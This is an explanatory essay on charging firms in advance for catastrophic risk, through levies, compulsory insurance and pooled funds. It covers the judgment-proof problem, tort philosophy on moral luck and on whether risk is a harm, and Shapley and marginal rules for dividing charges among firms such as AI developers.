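# Charging for Catastrophic Risk in Advance: Risk Levies, Compulsory Insurance and Pooled Funds

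## Why lawsuits after the event fail for the largest harms

An ex ante charge is a payment that a person or firm must make for creating a risk, whether or not harm follows. One form is the levy, a compulsory charge on each unit of activity, such as a barrel of oil. Another is compulsory insurance, which a firm must buy before it may operate. The insurance covers the damage the firm might do, and the premium is the charge. A pooled fund holds money that many risk creators have paid or pledged, and it pays for harm that any of them causes. Contributions that members promise in advance but pay only after an accident are called retrospective premiums. The duty to pay them still exists before the harm. Governments have used these devices for nuclear power stations, oil shipping and terrorism. In the 2020s several writers began to propose them for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

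The ordinary legal remedy is ex post liability, a duty to compensate those harmed that courts enforce after the harm has occurred. In common-law countries, much of it belongs to the law of torts, under which a victim (the plaintiff) sues the alleged wrongdoer (the defendant). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that the plaintiff must establish every element of the wrong to win. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused without proof of fault, while under the negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law required.

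### How damages are meant to produce care

Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives a potential injurer a reason to be careful beforehand. Economists describe this second effect in terms of expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage is an expected harm of $1 million. A firm that would have to pay for all of the damage has an expected liability of $1 million too, so any precaution that reduces that liability by more than it costs is worth taking.

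The standard formal treatment is *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In the model, x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and the harm if an accident happens is written here as H. Society does best when the sum of care spending and expected harm, x + p(x)·H, is as small as possible. At that point 1 = −p′(x)·H, so the last dollar spent on care removes one dollar of expected harm. A firm that always pays H after an accident minimises the same sum, so it chooses the same level of care without anyone instructing it.

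This arrangement is attractive, and the case for charging in advance must account for what would be lost. Nobody in government needs to know p(x) or H before the event. The firm usually knows its own hazards better than an official would, and the court sees the damage instead of having to forecast it. Shavell gives the example of a man felling a tree in his back yard, where no safety authority could know much about the danger to the neighbour's garage. Liability is also cheap to run, since courts have work to do only when something goes wrong, while inspectors have to be paid in quiet years too. An authority setting a tax on a risky activity lacks the court's advantage, because it must choose the amount while the harm is still uncertain.

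### The judgment-proof problem

All of this assumes that the injurer can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court would award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applied the term to anyone who could not pay the full amount they owed, not only to those with no money. His examples include large companies, since a drug with harmful side effects, an explosion, an oil spill or a release of radioactive material could each exhaust the assets of the company responsible.

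The mechanism is simple. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, exactly as if the harm had been $30,000. The remaining $70,000 has no influence on what that person does beforehand. In general, a firm with assets A that faces a possible harm H minimises

x + p(x)·min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. Once H is larger than A, the firm's choice of care no longer depends on H at all. A disaster ten times worse calls forth no more precaution.

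Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs an activity that could cause $100 billion of harm. The probability of the accident is 1%, and $200 million of safety spending would cut it to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so society would gain $500 million from spending $200 million. But the firm's own expected liability would fall only from $100 million (1% of its assets) to $50 million. It would pay $200 million to save $50 million, so it does not spend, even if it knows all of these probabilities precisely. Under strict liability, its assets would have to exceed $40 billion before the precaution paid for itself.

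A charge equal to expected harm reverses the decision. The firm would owe $1 billion if it did nothing and $500 million if it took the precaution, so spending $200 million on safety would cut its charge by $500 million. This incentive exists because the charge falls when the risk falls; a flat fee of $1 billion would give the firm no reason to spend on safety. The firm can also pay the charge, which is a tenth of its assets, while the harm itself is ten times its assets. Many other operators that could never pay for an accident could pay a charge based on its expected harm. Shavell made a similar point about a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars, but whose expected losses were near $100,000 because accidents were unlikely.

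Besides taking too little care, a judgment-proof firm will take up activities it should avoid. In the example, running the activity responsibly costs society at least $700 million ($200 million of precaution plus $500 million of remaining expected harm), so the activity is worth having only if it yields more than that. The firm takes no precaution and expects to lose $100 million, so it will go ahead if the activity yields more than $100 million. Shavell gave the case of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because its expected penalty could not exceed its assets.

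The negligence rule gives firms a somewhat stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that meets the legal standard escapes liability. If the standard in the example required the $200 million of spending, compliance would remove the whole expected bill of $100 million instead of half of it. A firm with $10 billion would still not comply, but one with slightly more than $20 billion would, compared with the $40 billion needed under strict liability. However, a careful firm pays nothing for the harm it does cause, so its victims go without compensation and the firm has no reason to consider whether the activity is worth the remaining risk.

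Such firms usually won't solve this problem by buying insurance either. The person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. In Shavell's model, a firm indifferent to risk never buys such a policy, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

Shavell examined the other obvious remedies and found limits to each. Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets would shut out firms that are willing and able to pay for the expected losses. Holding a firm's parent company or shareholders liable helps to the extent that they have their own money at stake and can control what the firm does. Criminal penalties deter people whom the threat of bankruptcy does not, but they are costly to impose. Safety regulation works regardless of what the firm owns, but regulators must know which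 precautions to require, and a firm that fully complies still pays nothing for the remaining risk.

The 1983 paper, a version of which was published in 1984, includes a numerical example of how much dilution it takes before liability is no longer the best tool. It adds a second source of dilution, the probability q that an injurer is sued at all, so the firm minimises x + p(x)·q·min(A, H). The harm that different parties might do is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability alone did better than the best uniform safety standard, which required everyone to spend $86.12 on care, when injurers had assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, and also when they had $70,000 and a 65% chance. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, the uniform standard did better, and adding liability to it brought no improvement.

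These figures come from an illustrative accident function, so they don't establish general thresholds. Even so, the case in which liability loses is a mild one, since assets of $60,000 exceed the average harm of $55,000 and half of all injurers face a suit. Liability is much less suited to a firm whose assets would cover only a tenth of the harm. In the other two cases, the best policy combined a minimum safety standard of $70 or $76 with liability, which led the more dangerous parties to exceed the minimum. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, concluded that the law should control ordinary torts mainly through liability and constrain serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

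### Three ways for liability to fail

Lawsuits can fail for several reasons besides the defendant's inability to pay, and what money collected in advance can do depends on the reason. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan complained that earlier writers had treated "judgment proof" (unable to pay) and "disappearing defendant" (never caught) as synonyms. The largest harms may also leave nobody to bring a case.

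*The harm exceeds the defendant's assets.* Suppose a court correctly identifies the responsible firm and awards victims $100 billion, but the firm has only $10 billion. The victims recover at most ten cents on the dollar. Collecting money in advance can improve compensation, because an insurer or a pooled fund can hold more than a single firm. It can also improve deterrence if each firm's payment reflects its risk. But a pooled fund can still be too small. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) classes both nuclear accidents and failures of advanced AI among harms that could exceed any industry's capacity to compensate. In that case, even a fund that included every firm in the industry would run out of money.

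*Many parties contributed and no one can prove their shares.* In Shavell's example, a patient's lung cancer might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Some harms appear decades later. Others are so widely spread that no single victim would find a lawsuit worth the trouble. Greater wealth doesn't solve these problems. If losing a suit would take all of a firm's assets, a firm with $100 billion and a one-in-ten chance of losing has the same expected bill as a firm with $10 billion that is certain to lose. A fund can still compensate victims, since it can pay claimants who prove their injury without requiring them to prove which contributor caused it. Deterrence is harder to restore, because the fund has to charge its members in proportion to risks that no court could apportion. If it charges them all alike, the charge gives none of them a reason to be careful. However, the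 fund may base its charges on averages and estimates, while a court judgment requires proof against a particular defendant.

*No court or claimant survives.* A catastrophe might destroy the legal system or kill everyone who could have sued. In Shavell's formula, q is then zero and the liability term disappears, whatever the firm owns. The firm's owners would still have a motive for care because they want to stay alive, but the law of damages does not strengthen it. Compensation is impossible, however large the fund. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and notes that governments are judgment-proof against it too. Money collected in advance can help only by deterrence, by making the dangerous act more expensive when someone is deciding whether to do it. Trout's mandatory indemnity programme and Gabriel Weil's punitive damages for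 smaller, related accidents are both meant to do this.

The same activity can run into all three failures at different scales of harm. A scheme that pays reliably for moderate disasters may therefore offer no protection against the worst disaster unless its charges also change behaviour.

### American practice for AI in late 2026

The United States has so far relied largely on liability after harm occurs to deal with the risks of AI. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, former chief White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would do more for safety than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told developers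 that they must report incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and warned of unspecified consequences.

It is unsettled whether an AI developer or its customer would pay for a harm. A model's behaviour depends on both the company that built it and the customer who deploys and instructs it, and Eastland found few precedents that divide responsibility between them or establish how careful a developer must be. Legal experts also doubted that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws were strong enough for the federal government to use. In Shavell's model, uncertainty over who pays lowers q for both developer and customer, since the other might have to pay instead. This weakens deterrence even for harms that a large AI company could easily afford.

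Existing law has some force. American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, and following common practice is no complete defence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which the court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent for omitting a cheap precaution that all its competitors also omit, and voluntary safety standards might serve as evidence of what was reasonable. This argument helps most with medium-sized accidents that have an identifiable cause. It does not raise the ceiling that a company's assets place on its expected penalty. Europe offers no ready model either, because the European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

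One group of plaintiffs has asked a court to act before the harm occurs. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might someday destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs include the development of superintelligence among the practices they call unlawful, according to a blog post describing the complaint (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze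 Frontier AI*, 2026). When that post appeared on 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

A court order to stop development would avoid every failure described above, because it depends neither on the defendants' assets nor on anyone's ability to sue after a disaster. But the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that the development itself already breaks the law, and if they succeed, the order would stop even projects whose benefits exceed their expected harm. A charge on the risk would let the developer decide whether to pay it and proceed.

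## Charging for the risk imposed instead of the harm done

A charge on risk takes money from people who have harmed nobody, most of whom never will. It may be good policy but still unfair if a person owes nothing until someone has suffered a loss. Philosophers of law have mostly debated this using the example of road accidents, because drivers are often careless but seldom hit anyone.

### Two careless drivers

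Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, imagined two drivers, Fortune and Fate, who both look away from the road at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune looks back at the road and drives on, but Fate misses the traffic slowing ahead and hits a motorcyclist, Mr. Hurt, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life. Hurt sues Fate for $5 million, enough to bankrupt him, while Fortune owes nothing. Such lapses are common. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation study, which found that a "good" driver in Washington, one with no accident in the past five years, made at least nine errors in an average five minutes of driving.

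Philosophers use the term moral luck for the general problem that our judgement of a person depends on something the person did not control. Thomas Nagel, who made the problem famous with Bernard Williams, described a truck driver who has neglected his brakes and kills a child. Had no child run into the road, the driver would have had only a minor lapse to regret. Keating distinguishes luck's effect on how much blame the driver deserves from its effect on how much he must pay to repair the harm.

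David Enoch and Andrei Marmor, as summarised in Baker's *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents* (2008), argue that luck does not affect blame, so the two drivers deserve the same blame and it is a mistake to judge the unlucky one more harshly. If they are right, it is harder to explain why only one driver pays. But the difficulty remains even if the unlucky driver did do something worse. Baker asks why that driver should pay so much and the lucky one nothing, when both were equally careless.

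The traditional answer is that damages are for repairing an injury, and Fortune injured nobody. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of this answer using a case discussed in *Causation and Liability*, in which Tice and Simonson both act badly but only Tice is responsible for the injury to Summers. She thought fairness required Tice alone to pay, even if the two were equally blameworthy. The theories below either make the lucky party pay as well or relieve the unlucky one of having to pay.

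### Making the risk the source of the debt

Under standard theories of liability, a person owes compensation only if someone else was harmed, they caused the harm and, usually, they were at fault. McCarthy (1996), in *Liability and risk*, criticised all three conditions and proposed that liability should depend on the risk a person imposed on another. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, derived the duty to pay from what he called the Risk Thesis, that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us.

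This sounds far too strict, since driving to work imposes some risk on other people. McCarthy replied that rights are not absolute. Someone who needs a little of an absent neighbour's medicine to save his life may take it but must then compensate the neighbour, and the best explanation of that duty is that he infringed a right. An infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. For a risk, McCarthy measured the burden by the expected harm, so a very small risk needs very little good to justify it. Ordinary driving is therefore permissible, although it infringes rights and creates a duty to compensate.

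McCarthy offered two ways to discharge that duty. Suppose you are neutral about risk and someone imposes on you a one-in-ten risk of losing $100. Under the Direct Payment Rule, they pay you $10 now, which leaves your prospects as good as they were before. Under what McCarthy called the Natural Lottery Rule, they guarantee you $100 if the loss occurs and nothing otherwise. This also restores your prospects, and it requires the same payments as ordinary tort law. On this reading, Fortune and Fate each owed the same guarantee to the people they endangered while looking at the shoes, and luck decided only which of them had to pay.

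He thought that the Natural Lottery Rule should govern most risks because it is much easier to follow. For a 1-in-10,000 risk, the Direct Payment Rule requires 10,000 payments for every one under the Natural Lottery Rule. It also requires people to find out who endangered whom, and by how much. The guarantee avoids that last problem, since a person who is sure of full compensation for the harm is compensated for the risk whatever its probability was. However, McCarthy's claim of equivalence assumes that the person giving the guarantee is certain to honour it.

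In some cases, no guarantee of later payment would be enough. McCarthy imagined a hospital accident that exposes a visitor to radiation and slightly raises her chance of an incurable, fatal cancer. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, point out that no sum paid after she falls ill is likely to make up for her death, but she might have accepted such a small risk beforehand for a modest payment.

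Schroeder (1990), in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks*, argued from fairness to the person acting. In a passage that Handfield and Pisciotta quote, he called it unfair to judge people by information they did not have when they decided. Fate and Fortune had the same information and took the same chance, so by this reasoning they should owe the same amount. Schroeder advocated pooling the risks. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a similar scheme, which they call the Hybrid Rule. Everyone who imposes a risk owes its expected harm, and the money goes to whoever is injured. In their example, each of ten drivers imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine, so each driver owes nine contributions of $10. The total is $900, which matches the cost of the 4.5 injuries that the ten would cause on average. The amount a driver owes depends only on the risk, though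 the contributions fall due only if someone is hurt.

Jules Coleman's case for a pooled fund did not require calculating risk. He long defended what Perry, in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, calls the annulment theory, on which corrective justice (the part of justice concerned with putting wrongs right) requires eliminating wrongful gains and losses. The theory requires that Hurt's loss be made good, but it leaves open who must do it. All the drivers who were at fault, including Fortune, could pay into one fund that compensates every victim of careless driving. The total they owe must equal the wrongful losses, but society may choose how to divide it among them. Luck then doesn't affect how much one careless driver pays compared with another, although everyone's bill still depends on how many accidents there were.

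Waldron favoured public insurance, which moves the cost further from the individual driver. The community would compensate Hurt, and neither Fate nor Fortune would owe damages, so luck would no longer affect what each driver owes. On its own, this would also remove the incentive for care that damages provide, so a government that adopted it would need fines or safety rules as well.

None of these proposals eliminates luck. Handfield and Pisciotta concede that people do not fully control how much risk they impose. Goldberg and Zipursky, who replied to Schroeder and Waldron in *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007), observe that a driver may be lucky to have more skill than average. Under a charge on risk, less skilled drivers would still pay more.

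Ordinary car insurance already reduces the role of luck in what drivers pay. Nearly every driver contributes to the money that pays for accidents, so careless drivers who hit nobody help to pay for those who do. Baker reports that individual American defendants almost never pay a claim themselves, and concludes that luck among drivers is a weak reason to abandon fault-based liability. He is more troubled by luck among victims. He says insurance would remove the problem of luck among drivers completely only if cover matched the full liability and premiums depended on how riskily people behave, regardless of their accident record. Car insurance comes close enough to meeting these conditions for most crashes.

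### Whether risk is a harm

One objection to theories that charge the lucky party is that Fortune drove past without leaving anyone on the street worse off, so it is unclear what he would be paying for. Stephen Perry argued that exposure to a risk is not in itself a harm. As Handfield and Pisciotta present it, his argument starts from two meanings of probability. Epistemic probability is how strongly a reasonable person should expect something, given the evidence. Objective probability is independent of anyone's evidence, and Perry treated it as the proportion of similar acts that lead to harm.

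Suppose the evidence suggests a 25% chance that an act will injure someone, but the objective probability is zero. Perry thinks we would then say that the act only appeared risky, and it is implausible that anyone was harmed. So if risk is ever a harm, objective risk is the better candidate. But objective probability depends on which acts count as similar. Say a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at someone, pulls the trigger and finds the chamber empty. One in six of all such trigger-pulls would fire, but none would with the cylinder in exactly this position. If the universe is deterministic, a sufficiently fine classification always gives a probability of zero or one. In practice we use the narrowest class for which we have figures, so the size of the "harm" would change as our knowledge improved, whereas the severity of a broken leg would not.

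Other writers reached similar conclusions. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argued that imposing a risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, considered lawsuits over defective products that have not yet injured the plaintiff. American courts are divided on these suits. She concluded that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests, and that neither utilitarian theories nor theories of justice support making people pay for it.

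Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, instead proposed counting exposure to risk as a harm in its own right, alongside physical injury. She accepted that tort law awards no damages where nobody has been harmed, in a line that Adar and Perry (2023) quote in *Negligence Without Harm* (this Perry is not Stephen). According to the student journal Lex Loci (2013), she answered Stephen Perry that his deterministic world shows only that some exposures lead to no injury, which would matter if injuries were the only harms for which anyone could claim.

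That reply is coherent, but it does not identify what the exposed person has lost. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. His life goes exactly as it would have if she had taken a taxi. John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani side with Finkelstein, while Rowe disputes their view. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is harmful in few cases, if any, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere.

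A defender of charges can accept all of this. Handfield and Pisciotta agree with Perry that risk is not a harm and say that their theory requires only that imposing it is a wrong. The right standard for judging that wrong is the evidence available at the time, which negligence law already uses when it considers what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The man with the revolver acted wrongly even if a physicist could later show that the chamber was bound to be empty. Perry did not argue that negligence law should never make people pay for risk.

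This seems the better defence, but it leaves open who should receive the money. If Beth wronged Adam without harming him, paying him the expected cost of the injuries she risked causing him is hard to describe as compensation for a loss. A pool avoids this problem by charging Beth and paying people hit by drunk drivers, but it faces a different objection.

### One wrongdoer and one victim

Many theorists of corrective justice hold that a tort creates a bond between two particular people. Because Fate wronged Hurt, Fate owes Hurt, and nobody else's money can settle quite the same debt. Richard Wright, whom Handfield and Pisciotta cite, concluded that risk pools fail as corrective justice because the victim's right and the wrongdoer's duty must correspond. Arthur Ripstein objected that a risk-based theory cannot explain why the plaintiff's own loss determines the damages. Handfield and Pisciotta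 can answer that the loss does determine the damages under the Natural Lottery Rule. They admit, however, that a theory requiring causation probably describes existing law better than their own, which they offer as a standard for reform.

Coleman himself moved towards the two-party view. The review *Risks, Wrongs, and Responsibility* says that he was still arguing for annulment in 1992. In his book of that year, *Risks and Wrongs*, he combined it with a duty that falls on particular people. In *The Practice of Corrective Justice*, he restated the principle that those responsible for the wrongful losses of others must repair them. Handfield and Pisciotta nevertheless cite *Risks and Wrongs* for separating the question of who is liable from that of who gets paid. A later paper, *Corrective Justice, Well-being, and Responsibility*, objects that Coleman's appeal to responsibility and concern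 for human well-being does not justify tort law's two-party structure either.

If Wright is correct, a pool is not corrective justice, but that alone does not make it unjust, just as it does not make a tax unjust. A critic also has to show that the victim loses something that matters when a fund pays. Perhaps she does, if the fund replaces her right to hold the wrongdoer to account. A legislature could avoid that loss by letting the fund pay her first and leaving the wrongdoer liable for whatever the fund does not cover.

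Preserving the bond between wrongdoer and victim can also be unfair, as *Accident Law for Egalitarians* (Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann, 2006) illustrates with imaginary cases. David usually drives carefully, but he speeds to work one morning and blinds Amy. Ed speeds recklessly every day, relies on others to get out of his way and never pays anything. Bill is blinded in the same way as Amy and has the same bond with his wrongdoer, but he recovers much less because the driver who happened to hit him has only the minimum insurance and no other assets. The paper concludes that any fair system must include some liability for creating risk, though not necessarily as much as for causing harm.

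### One hundred firms

The disagreement is sharper for large industrial risks. Suppose 100 firms each have $1 billion in assets, and each firm imposes a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a $10 billion loss on the public. The expected harm is $1 million per firm per year, or $100 million for the industry. If the risks are independent, a given year has a 99% chance of passing without an accident. The rules discussed above would charge these firms very different amounts.

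| Rule | A year without an accident | A year in which one firm causes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for outcomes | Nobody pays | The firm owes $10 billion and can pay at most $1 billion |
| McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule | Each firm pays $1 million to the people it endangers | The same payments; nothing more is due |
| Handfield and Pisciotta's Hybrid Rule | Contributions are not called | Each firm pays $1 million, giving the victims $100 million |
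| Coleman's pool, if all 100 firms are at fault and share equally | Nobody pays | Each firm pays $100 million, giving the victims $10 billion |
| Waldron's public insurance | No firm pays | The public pays $10 billion |

McCarthy's reasoning supports charging these firms in advance. He preferred the Natural Lottery Rule because it is easier to comply with, but here no firm can comply with it. A promise of $10 billion from a firm that owns $1 billion has an expected value of at most $100,000 a year, while the risk imposes a burden of $1 million a year. By his test, at least nine tenths of the risk goes uncompensated, even in years when nothing happens. Paying the $1 million directly would take a thousandth of the firm's assets. A firm could also back its promise by buying $10 billion of cover, but it would then be paying for the risk through the premium.

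But the practical objections to direct payment still apply. If a million people live within reach of each plant, each would receive a dollar a year, and posting it would use up much of the money. A pool is cheaper to run, but it cannot work like the ten drivers' arrangement. There is a 99% chance that the drivers' contributions will fall due because at least one injury occurs, but for the firms the chance is about 1%, and a single year's contributions cover only a hundredth of the loss. The pool therefore has to collect its $1 million from every firm every year and save it, or else charge far more after an accident, as Coleman's pool would.

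Perry's argument matters for how much each firm should pay. Suppose one plant has a crack that no inspection could reveal, and the other 99 are sound. In a deterministic world the 99 firms imposed no objective risk, yet each pays $1 million. They can fairly complain only if someone could have known which plants were sound, and nobody could. Choosing the comparison class is harder. Suppose engineers discover that the 20 oldest plants each have a 1-in-2,500 chance of disaster and the other 80 a 1-in-40,000 chance. The industry's total expected harm is still $100 million, but each older plant should now pay $4 million a year and each newer one $250,000. Judged by the better information, the owners of newer plants had been paying four times too much. Perry's problem about harm thus reappears as a problem about measurement, which any formula for dividing the charge will have to address.

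A second dispute concerns firms that take every reasonable precaution and still leave a 1-in-10,000 chance of harm. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that their theory could stay close to negligence law by counting a risk as imposed only when someone is careless. On that definition, 100 careful firms would owe nothing. Under McCarthy's Risk Thesis they would still owe compensation, because even a permissible risk infringes a right. Keating reaches a similar result for a different reason. He argues that modern accidents usually arise from organised activities, and that charging the activity as a whole is fairer than charging the individual whose act happened to cause the accident. A levy on every plant, barrel or voyage therefore needs a premise like McCarthy's or Keating's, while a charge on careless operators needs only the weaker claim that carelessness is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone.

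On these figures, the case for the charge is stronger. Liability for outcomes preserves the link between wrongdoer and victim, but it leaves most of the loss unpaid and charges 99 firms nothing for the same conduct as the firm it ruins. The case for liability would be stronger if every firm owned $50 billion, because each could then honour its guarantee, nobody would have to estimate a probability, and the main remaining objection would be that one firm had bad luck.

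### Harms that leave no claimants

Suppose that the possible accident would kill everyone who could claim. McCarthy's two rules then give completely different results. The Natural Lottery Rule compensates people for a risk only through the money they will receive if the harm occurs, and here they would not be alive to receive it. A direct payment keeps its value because people receive it while they can still use it. Jones's exposure to radiation raises the same problem on a small scale, since she could not be compensated after her death.

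The objections to charging in advance are also weaker for such a risk. A pool cannot come between the victim and the wrongdoer when neither will be there afterwards. Someone who insists that a debt requires an actual harm must accept that no firm will ever owe anything for a risk of this kind, because by the time the harm occurs there is no one left to be owed. A defender of corrective justice might accept this and say that such a risk should be prohibited. McCarthy left room for that answer by allowing that some burdens may be so great that no amount of good could justify imposing them. Whether a payment could ever make such a risk acceptable is a separate question from whether the firm owes one.

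After the disaster there would be no one to compensate, whether under the Hybrid Rule or from Coleman's pool. The money from the charge would have to go to the people at risk beforehand, or pay for precautions that make the disaster less likely.

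## Calculating a charge and dividing it among contributors

The 100 firms in the last example posed equal and independent risks, so each owed a hundredth of the industry's expected harm. Real firms differ in size and in how careful they are, and one firm's conduct can make another's more dangerous. To charge them, an authority needs an estimate of the total expected harm, a rule for dividing it and something it can measure at each firm.

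### From a harm to a bill

Written as a formula, a firm owes s × p × H, where s is its share of the expected harm, p × H.

The authority must decide which losses count as H. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when an American bank fails, charges banks for the risk to its insurance fund. A failure can also hurt shareholders, people with more than the insured $250,000 in an account, and local businesses that lose their source of credit. The premium does not cover those losses, so the public still bears them.

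The FDIC can estimate p from experience because many hundreds of banks have failed. For small banks, the FDIC's *Method to Derive Pricing Multipliers and Uniform Amount* uses a statistical model of the probability that a bank will fail within three years. No such record exists for a harm that has never happened, so Trout would survey experts about AI. The charge is proportional to p, so an estimate of p that is ten times too high makes the charge ten times too high.

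The charge must also be based on something an official can observe. Output and size are easy to measure, but a charge on output rewards a firm only for producing less. Trout criticises the fees American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity on these grounds. The government calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so the fee could have influenced only how powerful a plant to build. A charge based on assessed risk can reward many more kinds of care, but someone has to assess the risk.

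Finally, the authority has to revise its figures. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FDIC began in 2007 to set premiums for the safest small banks by the chance that their supervisory rating would be cut within a year. It could not model failure because very few banks had failed in the preceding years. The financial crisis produced enough failures to model, and in 2016 the FDIC switched to predicting failure. Constant revision would keep charges closest to the risk but make them hard to plan for. When the FDIC sets the target size of its fund, the law requires it to consider how to prevent sharp swings in rates.

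### When risks interact

Suppose two firms are developing a technology that could cause a $1 trillion loss. Either firm alone would create a 1% chance of the loss. Together they create a 4% chance, because they cut corners to compete with each other. The expected harm is $40 billion, and half of it comes from this competition.

If each firm paid only for the risk it would create alone, it would owe $10 billion, and nobody would pay for the $20 billion in expected harm that the race adds. One alternative is to charge each firm for its marginal contribution, the amount by which total risk would fall without it. Removing either firm would cut the risk from 4% to 1%, so each firm's marginal contribution is 3 percentage points, or $30 billion. The two charges raise $60 billion, which is $20 billion more than the expected harm, because each firm pays for the whole effect of a race that either could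 end by leaving.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double charge. It averages a party's marginal contribution over every order in which the parties could be added. A firm that comes first adds 1 point of risk, and a firm that comes second adds 3. The average is 2 points, so each firm owes $20 billion and together they pay $40 billion.

For any number of firms, let v(S) be the expected harm that a group S would create by itself, and let N be the group of all n firms. The two charges for firm i are:

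marginal charge = v(N) − v(N without i)

Shapley charge = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out firm i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of firms in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley charges always add up to the total because the successive additions in any single order add up to it.

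Marginal charges give each firm the right incentive to withdraw. Suppose each project is worth $25 billion to its owner. With both firms active, the projects yield $50 billion and create $40 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $10 billion. With only one active, the project yields $25 billion and creates $10 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $15 billion, so one firm should leave. Under marginal charges, a firm whose rival is active pays $30 billion, which is more than its project is worth, so it does better to leave. The remaining firm then owes only $10 billion. Under Shapley charges, each firm pays $20 billion and keeps $5 billion, so both keep racing. But marginal charges do not determine which firm should leave, and each may wait for the other to do so.

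Marginal charges also give firms the right incentive to take precautions. Suppose one firm could cut the joint risk from 4% to 3% by slowing down, at a cost of $7 billion. Expected harm would fall by $10 billion. The firm's marginal charge would fall by the same amount, because v(N without i) does not depend on firm i's actions. Its Shapley charge would fall by only $5 billion, because the formula assigns half of the reduction to its rival, so the firm would not slow down.

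The drawback of the marginal rule is that it collects an extra $20 billion. If an authority returned $10 billion to each active firm, the net charge would be $20 billion, which is the Shapley charge with the Shapley incentives. To keep the marginal rule's incentives, the authority must use the money in a way that does not depend on whether a firm stays active. A government that mainly wants to deter can do this without difficulty, but a mutual fund whose members expect to pay only for their losses will probably prefer Shapley shares.

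Both rules need estimates of risks that nobody has observed, such as the danger from one firm if its rival had never existed. For ten firms, marginal charges require 11 estimates (one for the whole industry and one with each firm missing), while exact Shapley charges require 1,023. Neither rule accounts for who started the race. If one firm had offered to slow down and the other had refused, they would still owe the same amount, which the firm that made the offer could reasonably call unfair.

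### When any one contributor would have been enough

The two racing firms make each other more dangerous. In the opposite case, any one of several parties could cause the same harm alone. An example is five factories that discharge waste into a reservoir. Each year has a 1% chance of being dry, and in a dry year the waste from any one factory is enough to poison the water and cause $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If one factory stopped, the other four would still poison the reservoir, so each factory's marginal contribution is zero and marginal charges raise nothing.

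Each factory's owner can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway. An AI developer might say the same about releasing a dangerous model if several rivals were about to release equivalent ones. The developer's marginal contribution would be close to zero, though perhaps not exactly, since an earlier release leaves less time to prepare.

Shapley shares still work here. The first factory in any order adds the full 1 point of risk, and the others add nothing. Each of the five factories comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each owes $20 million, and the total is $100 million.

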